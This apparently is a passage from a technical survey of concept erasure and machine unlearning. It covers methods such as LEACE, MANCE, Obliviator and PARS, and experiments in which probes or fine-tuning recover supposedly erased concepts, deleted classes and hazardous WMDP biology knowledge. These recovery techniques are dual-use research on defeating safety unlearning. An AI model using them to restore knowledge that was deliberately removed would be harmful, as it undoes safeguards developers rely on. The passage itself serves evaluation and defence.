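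*LEACE* (2023) replaces this loop with a single formula based on a theorem: linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean. The xor example showed why equal means defeat linear predictors. To see the converse for two classes, start from the best constant guess, p = P(A = 1), and give the representation a small weight w. With natural logarithms, the slope of the average log loss at w = 0 is

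E[(p − A)X] = −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means. If the means differ, the slope is not zero, so a small weight in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ gives a lower loss than the constant guess.

An affine edit x → Px + b turns the difference between the means into P(μ₁ − μ₀), so it makes linear predictors fail exactly when P maps μ₁ − μ₀ to zero. An invertible affine map cannot make the means equal unless they already were, but a nonlinear invertible map such as xor can.

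Many matrices meet this condition, and LEACE uses the one that changes the vectors least in mean squared distance. Write δ for μ₁ − μ₀, μ for the overall mean and Σ for the covariance matrix. For two classes and an invertible Σ, the formula simplifies to

z = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

Suppose each representation is a pair (A + N, N), where the concept A is −1 or +1 equally often and N is independent noise with mean 0. The class means differ only in the first number. Ordinary projection sets that number to 0 and gives (0, N). LEACE uses the correlation between the two numbers to subtract only A, which gives (N, N). Both edits merge exactly the same vectors, so they keep the same information. But LEACE's output is closer to the original, which matters if later layers have to use it. To erase a concept throughout a network, the LEACE paper applies the edit at each layer in turn.

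### What probes recover after linear erasure

Classes with equal means can still differ in other ways. If a number is −1 or 1 equally often in one class and −3 or 3 equally often in the other, both means are 0, but a probe that squares the number identifies the class every time.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured how well nonlinear probes recover three concepts from the edited middle-layer representations of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters: the gender of a biography's subject, the safety of a response, and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). They fitted each eraser on 7,200 examples, trained a small neural network on the edited vectors, and tested the network on 2,400 other examples. They also tested LEACE followed by a projection that removes the two directions in which the classes' variances differ most. The table shows the network's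 average accuracy across the 13 models.

| Concept | Guessing the commoner class | After LEACE | After LEACE and variance step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |

INLP also left information behind. Across all the models and concepts, probes were about 14 percentage points more accurate than guessing after INLP, and about 19 points after LEACE.

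After LEACE, the probe predicted gender correctly 88.9% of the time for Llama 3.2 3B, but only 53.9% of the time for Gemma 3 12B, no better than guessing. For Gemma, the probe missed information that remained after LEACE. When Avitan and colleagues applied the variance step to LEACE's output, accuracy rose to 60.6%. By the data-processing inequality, this further projection cannot have added information about the gender of new examples.

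Sometimes even a linear probe can recover a concept after LEACE, if the observer knows something else about each example. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, consider hospitals that share representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The hospitals want to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Suppose that 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without, and that one number in the edited representation has these averages:

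| | Chest tube | No chest tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 3 | 0 |
| No collapsed lung | 8 | 5 |
| All patients | 4 | 4 |

Patients with and without a tube have the same overall average, as LEACE requires. But among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube average 3 points higher, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can use this difference to help predict who has a tube.

An eraser can't fix this without a cost. Suppose it also makes the averages equal within each diagnosis, so that they are m₁ for everyone with a collapsed lung and m₀ for everyone else. The overall averages for patients with and without a tube then differ by

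(0.8 − 0.2)(m₁ − m₀)

This is zero only if m₁ = m₀, in which case a linear probe can no longer detect the collapsed lung. He and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises whenever the task and the sensitive attribute are associated. In real X-rays, they found that LEACE left chest tubes detectable within each diagnosis, even though an attack that ignored the diagnosis did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. They propose making the averages equal within each diagnosis instead, which still allows the tube to be partly predicted from the diagnosis.

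He and colleagues also point out that LEACE guarantees equal means only for the data used to fit it. A linear probe's chance-level accuracy on those data is therefore no evidence of how well the eraser works on new examples.

### Labels that a projection adds to a dataset

A developer who fits a projection on a whole dataset and then publishes the edited vectors may reveal the labels through the projection itself. Suppose that four texts have the representations (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1). Every pair is √2, or about 1.41, apart, so the vectors contain no clue about how to group the texts. Now label the first two 0 and the last two 1, and project out the difference between the class means, (½, ½, −½, −½):

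| Label | Original | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,0,0,0) | (¾, −¼, ¼, ¼) |
| 0 | (0,1,0,0) | (−¼, ¾, ¼, ¼) |
| 1 | (0,0,1,0) | (¼, ¼, ¾, −¼) |
| 1 | (0,0,0,1) | (¼, ¼, −¼, ¾) |

The class means are now equal, but texts with the same label are still 1.41 apart, while texts with different labels are 1 apart. Anyone can use these distances to sort the texts into the two groups without knowing any labels. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the developer used the labels to choose the direction.

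The same happens with any n texts whose vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least n dimensions. After the projection, the vectors satisfy exactly one linear equation: the average of one class minus the average of the other is zero. An observer can solve for the coefficients, which are positive for one class and negative for the other.

Johansson proves a related result for this type of projection. A classifier that assigns a held-out text to the class with the nearer mean, computed from the remaining texts, is never right, except possibly in a tie. For example, suppose the edited texts of one class have the values −3, 1 and 2, so their mean is 0, and the other class also has a mean of 0. Without the 2, the first class has a mean of −1, so the 2 is closer to the mean of the other class.

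Johansson used INLP to try to remove information about whether a document expressed a positive or a negative opinion. Classifiers trained on part of the edited dataset were far less than 50% accurate on the rest, and almost 0% accurate when the representations were based on word counts. Johansson then used anti-clustering, which splits a dataset into two groups so that the members within each group are as different from one another as possible. This often recovered the original labels perfectly, especially when there were many more dimensions than documents. It worked even on random vectors with arbitrary labels.

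A common measure of the difference between the two classes' distributions kept falling during this process, even though the dataset became more informative about the labels. Developers can avoid the problem by fitting the projection on separate, unpublished data.

### Erasers designed to defeat nonlinear probes

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, a method that tries to match the classes' whole distributions instead of only their means. Obliviator trains a small neural network whose output has low HSIC (the kernel measure of dependence described earlier) with the concept but high HSIC with the original representation and, if the developer has them, the labels of a task to preserve. It then computes nonlinear functions of this output that have zero covariance with the concept and keeps the ones most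 closely related to the information to be preserved. It repeats both steps many times.

Akbari and colleagues note that a deterministic edit could shuffle the vectors among the groups, which an observer might be able to reverse. They therefore tested Obliviator with ten probes, some neural networks and some support vector machines, and reported the highest accuracy any probe reached. On BERT representations of biographies and tweets, Obliviator brought this accuracy close to that of always guessing the more common class. The best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 percentage points higher.

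Akbari and colleagues also tried a simpler eraser, a single larger network without the repeated steps. Neural probes could not predict gender from its output, but a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions in the output, the neural probes did just as well. The neural probes had failed at first because they were hard to train on the original output, even though it still contained the information.

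Most of Obliviator's running time is spent removing the last few points of a probe's accuracy. On a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, reducing the gender probe's accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took 38 seconds, while reducing it from 63% to chance took 70 minutes.

How much erasing a concept harms other tasks depends on how closely they are related to it. In one experiment, the task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, and the concept was its dialect, African-American or Standard American English, as a proxy for race. Akbari and colleagues varied the share of happy tweets that were in African-American English and gave the sad tweets the opposite proportions. They ran Obliviator until a probe's accuracy on dialect fell to 55%.

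| Happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose the test tweets have the 80% imbalance too, with equal numbers of happy and sad ones. Then 80% of the tweets in one dialect are happy, and 20% in the other. A classifier whose predictions are independent of dialect must label the same share of tweets happy in both. Whatever that share is, the error rates for the two dialects add up to at least 60%, so the average accuracy can't exceed 70%. Obliviator's 57.8% is well below this limit.

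Obliviator can also change the number of dimensions, in which case the edited vector no longer fits back into the model. MANCE, the method that Avitan and colleagues introduce, avoids this by moving each vector in small steps:

1. Train a nonlinear probe to predict the concept, and find the direction in which a small change to the vector would affect the probe's prediction most.
2. Find the nearest unedited representations of real texts, and keep only the part of that direction along which they vary.
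3. Shrink the vector's component along the result, moving it by at most a tenth of its average distance from those neighbours.

MANCE runs for 60 rounds and retrains the probe every eight. The second step keeps the vector close to those the model normally produces, which should preserve other information. The full version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and the variance step.

Avitan and colleagues allowed each eraser to lower accuracy on a related task, such as predicting a person's profession, by at most five percentage points. Within this limit, MANCE++ reduced the gender probe's average accuracy to 53.9%, the same as guessing, and lowered accuracy on profession by 1.4 points. Across all three concepts, it brought the probe to within half a point of guessing in 34 of the 38 cases where it met the limit, while Obliviator did so in 13 of 39. A version of MANCE++ that could move vectors in any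 direction left the probe about 10 points above guessing, so the restriction in the second step seems to matter.

These figures probably make the erasers look somewhat better than they are. For each iterative method, Avitan and colleagues reported the round in which the probe's test accuracy was closest to chance, which favours rounds where the probe happened to do badly. They also used only one type of probe, and the Gemma result shows that this type can miss information.

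Neither Obliviator nor MANCE forces men's and women's vectors to coincide exactly. A finite set of states will therefore usually remain distinct in exact arithmetic, so an observer with unlimited computing power who knew the model and the eraser could still identify the prompt. The experiments show that these methods can hide a concept from the probes tested, but not that they meet the strict condition for removal.

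### The damage a linear eraser must do

Cai and colleagues calculate how much an eraser must disturb the classes that a classifier is supposed to keep. The classifier's last layer has a weight vector w_r for each retained class r and gives a representation z the score w_r·z for that class. A linear eraser T changes this score to w_r·Tz. They measure the disturbance by squaring the change in each retained class's score, averaging over inputs from the retained classes, and summing over those classes.

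The calculation assumes that each class is Gaussian, with its own mean and a covariance matrix shared by all classes. A linear eraser that gives the forgotten classes equal means then also gives them identical distributions, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish them. Real representations can be far from this ideal. In the language models above, nonlinear probes could still distinguish men's vectors from women's after LEACE, so those vectors did not fit the assumption.

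Suppose that there are two forgotten classes and that u is a vector of length 1 along the difference between their means. To erase the difference, T must send u to zero. Suppose also that the retained representations are equally large on average in every direction, so that the average of zzᵀ is the identity matrix. If W is the matrix whose rows are the vectors w_r, the cost is the sum of the squared entries of W(I − T). This sum is at least the squared length of W(I − T)u, and Tu = 0, so

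cost ≥ ‖W(I − T)u‖² = ‖Wu‖² = Σ (w_r·u)²

Projecting out u alone achieves this minimum. For example, if the only retained class has weights (3,4) and u = (1,0), the minimum over all linear erasers that work is 9. If u = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the weights, the minimum is zero. With more forgotten classes, the minimum is the sum of the same quantity over mutually perpendicular directions that span the differences between their means. A change of coordinates extends the result to retained representations that are larger in some directions than in others.

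In tests on pictures of objects and faces and on recordings of speakers, the formula closely predicted the measured damage (R² between 0.93 and 1.00). The directions that separated the forgotten classes lay almost entirely within the space the classifier used for the retained classes, so the damage was rarely small.

The bound applies only to linear maps. SCOPE avoids it with the gate described earlier, which reads the classifier's scores and projects mainly the inputs that look like a forgotten class. For a gate that is either open or closed, Cai and colleagues prove that

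cost ≤ κ√α

Here α is the share of retained inputs for which the gate opens by mistake, and κ doesn't depend on the gate. If the gate misses a share ε of the inputs from K forgotten classes, no probe can tell those classes apart with accuracy above 1/K + ε. With 20 forgotten classes and 2% of their inputs missed, the limit is 7%. A gate that made no mistakes would erase the differences between the forgotten classes without harming the other classes. An observer might still be able to tell that an input came from one of the forgotten classes, because the guarantee covers only the differences between them.

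Cai and colleagues tested the effect of the gate by making a network forget 10 speakers. They then trained new linear probes on the edited representations:

| Eraser | Accuracy on retained speakers | Accuracy on forgotten speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Projection without a gate | 80.9% | 0.0% |
| SCOPE | 92.4% | 0.0% |
| Gate with random directions | 92.1% | 89.4% |

The gate protected the retained speakers, but erasing the others also required the right directions. SCOPE was less successful on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. After it erased 20 classes, a linear probe still told them apart with 20.8% accuracy, compared with 5% by chance. The gate relies on the classifier's scores, and this classifier makes more mistakes than the one for speakers, so the gate probably missed more of the inputs it should have edited.

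## What recovery tests show about unlearned models

Most unlearning methods train a model further instead of applying a known function to its vectors, so researchers have no formula to check for an inverse. They test these methods by trying to recover what the model should have forgotten. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) described early on how a system that reads handwritten digits can stop answering "9" while it still contains information about nines.

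### Mapping features back to the originals

In *OPC* (July 2025), Jung, Jung and colleagues looked for a single linear map that would undo the effect of unlearning. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, then used 12 existing methods to make the classifiers forget three of the ten classes. With most methods, accuracy on the forgotten classes fell to zero or close to it.

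They then computed the matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖f₀(x) − W f_u(x)‖²

where f₀(x) and f_u(x) are the features of a picture x before and after unlearning, and the sum runs over a small set of pictures kept out of training. They multiplied the unlearned features by W and passed the result to the original model's last layer. In a second test, they fitted a new last layer to the unlearned features directly. This required labelled pictures but not the original model. The table shows accuracy on training pictures from the forgotten classes, for the 11 methods with full results.

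| Model | CIFAR-10, mapped back | CIFAR-10, new last layer | SVHN, mapped back | SVHN, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| 11 unlearning methods | 86.6–99.4% | 86.9–99.6% | 91.6–99.4% | 91.8–99.6% |
| Retrained without the classes | 70.3% | 72.0% | 88.4% | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the map brought accuracy to within 13 percentage points of the original model's for every method, and to within one point for three of them. On SVHN, the largest gap was 8 points, though one method had left accuracy at 73% before the recovery test. Another method replaced the network's last three layers and trained new ones without the forgotten classes, but the map still recovered 96.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

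For these classes, unlearning had therefore changed the features much as an invertible linear map would. But fitting W requires the original model's features, and anyone who has the original model can just use it. So the first test measures how much the features changed, while the second is closer to what someone with only the unlearned model could do.

### Why the model stops choosing the class

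In the experiments described earlier, Gao and colleagues showed that changing only the last layer can make a classifier appear to forget. They explain this by neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. In this pattern, the features of each class cluster tightly around the class mean, the means spread out evenly, and the last layer's weights for each class point in the same direction as its mean.

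Three classes in a plane could have means at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and weights equal to those means. A picture of the first class then scores 1 for its own class and −0.5 for each of the others. Gao and colleagues prove that if the means stay fixed, unlearning that raises the loss on the first class reverses that class's weights, for example to (−0.8, 0). The picture's features are still at (1, 0), but it now scores −0.8 for its own class and about −0.5 for the others, so the model never chooses the right class.

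Real classifiers followed this pattern. On CIFAR-10, the forgotten class's weights fell out of alignment with its mean, while the other classes' weights stayed mostly aligned with theirs. After unlearning with random labels, a rule that assigns each picture to the nearest class mean still recognised the forgotten class 80.3% of the time.

### Comparison with a retrained model

A high probe score does not prove that traces of the deleted pictures remain. If the original model, the unlearned model and a model retrained without the class all give different pictures different features, then their features contain the same information about the class, though a probe may extract it more easily from some than from others.

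Gao and colleagues measured this with linear probes on three datasets. The table shows the probes' accuracy on the forgotten classes. NegGrad+ raises the loss on the forgotten class while training on the rest, and SCRUB trains the model so that its outputs differ from the original model's only on the forgotten class.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class of 10 forgotten | CIFAR-100, 1 of 100 | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 of 200 |
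|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Retrained without the classes | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 54.7% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.9% |

The results differ by dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, the forgotten classes were much easier to separate in all the unlearned models than in the retrained model, which is good evidence that the unlearned models' features still reflect the deleted data. On CIFAR-100, the probe did best on the retrained model, which had never seen the class, so the 79.0% for random labels is not evidence that a trace remains. On CIFAR-10, random labels left the class easier to recognise than retraining did, but NegGrad+ and SCRUB left it slightly harder.

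The same comparison weakens some of Jung and colleagues' results. On SVHN, the lowest recovery for an unlearned model was only about three points above the retrained model's 88.4%. Features that separate seven digits also separate the other three well. Jung and colleagues also reconstructed recognisable versions of the forgotten pictures from nearly every model, including the retrained one. They gave the attack the exact gradient each picture produced, so the reconstructions show what a gradient reveals about a picture, not that the model remembered it.

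In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) point out another weakness of labelled probes. Because a labelled probe trains on examples of the forgotten class, it may build a new region for that class even if unlearning left little structure behind. They therefore tested whether updating the last layer using only randomly generated feature vectors, with no real images, could restore the class. They used three datasets and three network designs, and compared each result with a model retrained without that class. Several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery, but only some of them allowed more than the retrained model did.

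Retrained models also differ from one another. Yong and colleagues trained ten of them with different random seeds and compared features using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score from 0 to 1 that ignores rotation and uniform scaling. On pictures of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, another retrained model averaged 0.800 against these ten. The original model scored 0.580, and models from three unlearning methods that had reduced accuracy on the class to zero scored 0.603, 0.517 and 0.087. These methods did not reproduce the effect of retraining. But an invertible map that stretches some directions more than others can also lower CKA, so a low score does not mean the features carry more information about the forgotten class.

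*An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (2024) proposes a more direct measure, the estimated mutual information between a network's intermediate features and the labels it should forget. According to Gao and colleagues, this measure also relies on a retrained model, which takes a lot of compute to produce.

Retraining is a clean comparison only if it starts from scratch. *Suppression or Deletion* reports that models retrained from pretrained checkpoints still allow a high degree of recovery, because they inherit features from pretraining. Jung and colleagues had this problem when they fine-tuned a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, because it had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains the same classes. With a new last layer, the model retrained without 20 classes recognised 92.0% of test pictures from those classes, compared with 93.6% for the original.

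### Directions that do not affect the output

Language models can also keep information that their last layer ignores. That layer multiplies the hidden state R by a matrix W to get a score for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(score of i) / Σ e^(score of j)

Adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. For example, suppose a model gives its three tokens the scores r₁ + r₃, r₂ + r₃ and r₃. Changing r₃ shifts all three equally. If r₃ is 1 when the author is a woman and 0 otherwise, and nothing else depends on gender, then gender can be read exactly from the hidden state but not at all from the output probabilities.

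Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, extend this to directions that affect the output slightly. They call a direction v of length 1 ε-insensitive if moving one unit along v changes all the scores by the same amount, give or take ε. Let A be the sensitive fact, C the prompt and O the token that the model outputs. The theorem splits the state's component along v into a part m that depends on A and random noise with variance τ². It assumes that the noise is Gaussian, and that the noise and the rest of the state are independent of A and C. Then, in bits,

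I(A;R) ≥ ½ log₂(1 + N(m)/τ²)

I(A;O|C) ≤ ε² Var(m) / ln 2

N(m) is the entropy power of m, which equals its variance if m is Gaussian. If m is Gaussian, m and the noise each have variance 1, and ε = 0.01, then the state contains at least half a bit of information about A, while the output contains at most 0.00014 bits.

The proof of the first bound starts with the state's component along v. The data-processing inequality implies that this component cannot hold more information about m than the whole state does. The component equals m plus noise, as in the earlier example of an author's age. An inequality for the entropy of sums extends the calculation to non-Gaussian m.

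For the second bound, take two possible facts whose values of m differ by d. Apart from a shared shift, the scores they produce differ by at most εd. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two resulting sets of token probabilities, a measure of how far apart they are, is then at most ε²d²/2. The bound follows because the average of d² over two independent draws of A is twice the variance of m.

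The theorem describes a simplified model with independent noise. In an ordinary language model, the hidden state is a fixed function of the prompt, so no such randomness remains once C and A are known. The first bound also becomes zero if A has only a few possible values, because the entropy power of a discrete variable is zero. The three-token example doesn't require independent noise or a continuous A, and it shows that suppressing an output need not remove anything from the state.

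Models differ in how many directions in their representations have no effect on the output. A classifier with 512 features and ten classes has at least 503 independent directions that don't affect its probabilities. LLaMA 2 7B may have none, because each hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether unlearning hides facts from a language model's output in such directions.

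### Recovering text from each layer

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a probe at each layer of several unlearned language models. Earlier tests had mostly asked a linear probe to choose among a few given answers, whereas these probes had to write the answer themselves. Each probe was a copy of the model's output layer, trained on hidden states for 80% of the forget set and tested on the other 20%. They used three benchmarks:

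- TOFU has questions and answers about invented authors. The forget set in this test had 400 of them, covering 20 authors. The model was Llama 3.2 1B.
- MUSE-News has passages from news articles and questions about them. The model was LLaMA 2 7B.
- WMDP covers hazardous knowledge, and this test used its biology questions. The model was Zephyr 7B.

On TOFU, almost all the methods leaked more of the forgotten information from hidden layers than from the output. On MUSE-News, the models' output reproduced almost none of the articles' wording, but probes at several layers recovered a significant amount of it. In one example, the model had to forget the year, 2005, of a party mentioned in a news article. After unlearning with the NPO method, the model answered 2004, but a probe at layer 28 still produced 2005.

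The WMDP results show how much a conclusion can depend on the probe. RMU, a method that pushes hidden states away from their usual values on hazardous topics, looked best on multiple-choice questions. Its model answered 31.2% correctly, compared with about 42% for two other methods and 25% for guessing. Earlier linear probes had also found little hazardous knowledge in its hidden layers. But when the probes wrote free text, RMU leaked substantially more than those two methods. The earlier result therefore showed only that the linear probes couldn't extract the information.

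This is potentially stronger evidence of retained knowledge than the image tests provide. An image contains the information needed to classify it, but a question about an invented author doesn't contain the answer, so a model that never read about the author should not know it. However, Reisizadeh and colleagues did not probe retrained models for comparison. Their probes are large, with about 131 million weights for LLaMA 2 7B, and were trained on other questions about the same authors and articles. Some answers may also be easy to guess. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the recovered text came from the unlearned model and how much from the probe's own training.

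### Contracting features to one point

Some methods try to change the features themselves. Jung and colleagues propose one-point contraction, which trains the classifier to keep its scores close to zero on the pictures to be forgotten. The loss is

average classification loss on retained pictures + average ‖s(x)‖ on forgotten pictures

where s(x) is the vector of class scores. If this vector is short, the model cannot be confident. Jung and colleagues derive the exact limit, and for ten classes and a length of at most 1, it implies that no class can have a probability above 24%. But this limits only the model's own last layer. A new last layer could multiply the same features by 1,000.

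Contraction did much better than the other methods on the recovery tests. The new last layer correctly classified only 33.3% of pictures from the three forgotten classes on CIFAR-10 and 47.2% on SVHN, both far below the retrained model's accuracy. Accuracy on the retained training pictures stayed above 99%.

Whether the method removed information depends on whether it merged the features or only shrank them. Shrinking is invertible, although it leaves information more vulnerable to noise. On forgotten CIFAR-10 pictures, the features had a CKA similarity of only 0.10 to the original features. Since CKA ignores uniform scaling, the method must have done more than shrink all the features equally.

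The recovery figures suggest that the features of the forgotten pictures came close to merging. If these features were identical, no classifier could do better than always naming the most common forgotten class. That would be right for a third of the CIFAR-10 pictures and, because 1 is the most common digit in SVHN, for about 47% of the SVHN pictures. The new last layer scored almost exactly this. But mapping the features back to the originals gave 45.0% on CIFAR-10 and 51.3% on SVHN, so some differences between the classes remained. On Tiny-ImageNet, identical features would have limited accuracy to 5% across the 20 forgotten classes, but the mapping gave 33.0% accuracy.

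One possible reason is that the loss acts on the scores, while recovery uses the features. Jung and colleagues argue that shrinking either one should work, because the last layer can stretch a vector only by a limited factor. This guarantees that short features give small scores, but long features also give scores near zero if they lie along directions that the last layer ignores.

Even a perfect contraction would leave information about the forgotten class. If the model forgets only airplanes, and every airplane's features move to zero while other pictures' features stay elsewhere, an observer can identify airplanes by their zero features. With ten equally common classes, the features still carry all 3.32 bits about the class. If three classes move to the same point, the observer can no longer distinguish among those three, and 2.85 bits remain. Removing all information about whether a picture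 is an airplane would require each feature value to be as common among airplanes as among other pictures, as in the earlier analysis of erasers.

Projection can also leave information about the forgotten class in the features. *POUR* assumes neural collapse and unlearns a class by projecting the features. In the example with three class means, projecting out the direction of the first mean moves the means to (0, 0), (0, 0.87) and (0, −0.87). The two retained classes are still evenly spread, but the forgotten class's mean is midway between theirs and distinct from both, so a new classifier can identify it.

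Contraction can also reveal which pictures someone asked to delete. When Jung and colleagues used it to forget a random tenth of the SVHN training pictures, the model's accuracy was 92.6% on new pictures but fell to 7.5% on the forgotten ones. A model retrained without the forgotten pictures still classified 92.9% of them correctly, because it had learned from similar ones. So if the contracted model does unusually badly on a picture, that picture is likely to be a deleted one.

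### Moving features during unlearning

Gao and colleagues propose a different remedy, based on their explanation of why classifiers appear to forget. They fix the last layer's weights for each class to that class's mean features, so that unlearning can't succeed just by reversing the weights. With random labels as the unlearning method, the CIFAR-10 model still recognised the forgotten class 80.7% of the time, and a linear probe did so 85.7% of the time. With UNSIR, which trains on noise designed to disrupt a class and then repairs the rest of the model, these figures fell to 12.9% and 31.2%, while accuracy on the other classes was still 91.8%. The probe's 31.2% is far below the 77.4% for a retrained model, so UNSIR did much more than undo the influence of the training pictures.

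For language models, Reisizadeh and colleagues introduce Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), which minimises

forget loss + α × retain loss − β × average probe loss

PARS trains probes at four layers to reproduce the forgotten text, while training the model to make them fail. This added about two hours to training on each benchmark. In the example about the party, a probe on the PARS model produced an unrelated phrase instead of the year.

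PARS reduced leakage in the model's answers but did not eliminate it. On TOFU, answers matched the forgotten facts 26.7% of the time for the original model, 15.6% for the best competing method and 13.0% for PARS. Reisizadeh and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers would match at 84.3% for the original model and 73.7% for PARS. Some of these matches may be lucky guesses. PARS also gave the forgotten text a far lower probability score (−104.6) than any other model in the comparison (−1.8 to −6.3). A model that had never read the text would probably not give such an extreme score, so the score might reveal what the developer had tried to suppress.

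After brief fine-tuning on part of the forgotten MUSE-News data, PARS scored 26.8 on reproducing the articles' wording, 35% lower than the 41.3 scored by SAM, a method designed to withstand such fine-tuning. The paper's text gives the reduction as 61%, which does not match its results table.

Training against one probe offers no guarantee against others, as the earlier experiments on census data showed.

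Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Representation Unlearning*, leave the model's weights unchanged and learn a map g that edits the features just before the last layer. For a retained picture with features z, the loss is ½‖z − g(z)‖², which is zero if the map leaves those features alone. For a forgotten picture, it is the average of

½‖z′ − g(z)‖²

where z′ is the features of a picture drawn at random from the whole dataset. They report that this forgets more reliably and harms other performance less than methods that change the weights. A version for developers who no longer have the retained data uses the last layer's weights in place of each class's mean features.

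The second loss is meant to make forgotten pictures indistinguishable from the general population, but it is lowest when every forgotten picture moves to the overall mean, because the mean of a set of vectors is the point with the smallest average squared distance from them. This is another contraction to one point. In the three-class example, the overall mean is (0, 0), where no retained class lies, so an observer could again recognise the forgotten class by its position. Almudévar and Ortega's condition for forgetting, I(Z′;X_f) = 0, requires only that the edited features Z′ do not show which of the forgotten pictures X_f the model received. It doesn't require them to hide that the picture came from the forgotten set.

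The map g is either linear or a small neural network. A linear g is invertible unless it maps some direction to zero, and training by small steps may shrink a direction greatly without ever reaching zero. In that case, an observer who knows g could compute the original features and recognise the forgotten class as easily as before. Almudévar and Ortega derive their losses by treating the output of g as though it had Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. If the deployed model doesn't add that noise, their limit on the remaining information doesn't apply to it.

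## Removing knowledge from the weights

A language model's hidden states carry information about the prompt, and its weights carry information about the training data. Unlearning is meant to remove information from the weights, so the earlier theorems about hidden states do not establish whether it succeeds.

### Why hidden states do not show what a model has learned

Pimentel and colleagues' argument about probes implies that even an untrained network's states can hold full information about anything the input determines, including the answer to a question. If a question is drawn at random from a list of yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", the hidden state of a model with random weights carries the full 1 bit about the answer, although the model has not been trained on any text. This calculation assumes an observer who knows which answer goes with each state. Such an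 observer already has all the answers and uses the state only to identify the question.

By this measure, even a model retrained from scratch without the answers would contain them. To find out what a model has learned, one has to fix the question and let the answer vary. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948, but one can imagine a world in which it was 1949 and the training data said so. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training, and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure removes the fact completely if and only if

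I(U(θ);Y) = 0

The probabilities now range over the training sets that the model might have had. If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely and an observer can identify the right year from the unlearned weights 90% of the time, at least 0.53 bits of information about the year remain. The criterion applies only to facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the data. General knowledge of history rules out 1348, but it doesn't help an observer choose between 1948 and 1949.

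### Testing with independent facts

Retraining a large model for every alternative answer would take too much compute, so Deeb and Roger use a test that needs less. They collect facts that don't help predict one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and make a model unlearn all of them. They then fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts and ask it about the rest. If it answers correctly, the answers must come from its weights, because the facts used for fine-tuning don't contain them.

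They applied this test to Llama 3 8B, using 628 facts for fine-tuning and 157 for the final questions. They tried RMU and two other unlearning methods, one that raises the loss on the facts and one that trains the model on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU again allowed high recovery, but the other two methods kept accuracy below 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. Unlearning may therefore look more effective on benchmarks of invented facts than it is on knowledge from pretraining. As a control, the researchers took a model that had never seen the birthdays, fine-tuned it on some of them and tested it on the rest.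 It reached at most 31.2%, so the fine-tuning itself taught it little about the birthdays in the test.

Deeb and Roger also built a model that certainly still contained the facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and the test brought it back to 83%. But a model could store each fact in a different part of the network, in which case relearning some facts might not restore the others. The test can therefore show that information remains, but it can't prove that information is gone.

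Even a high score can mislead if the facts are not independent. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors in TOFU. Phi-1.5 predates TOFU, so its original training data included none of these authors, yet its accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly. The questions share patterns that help a model pick the right option.

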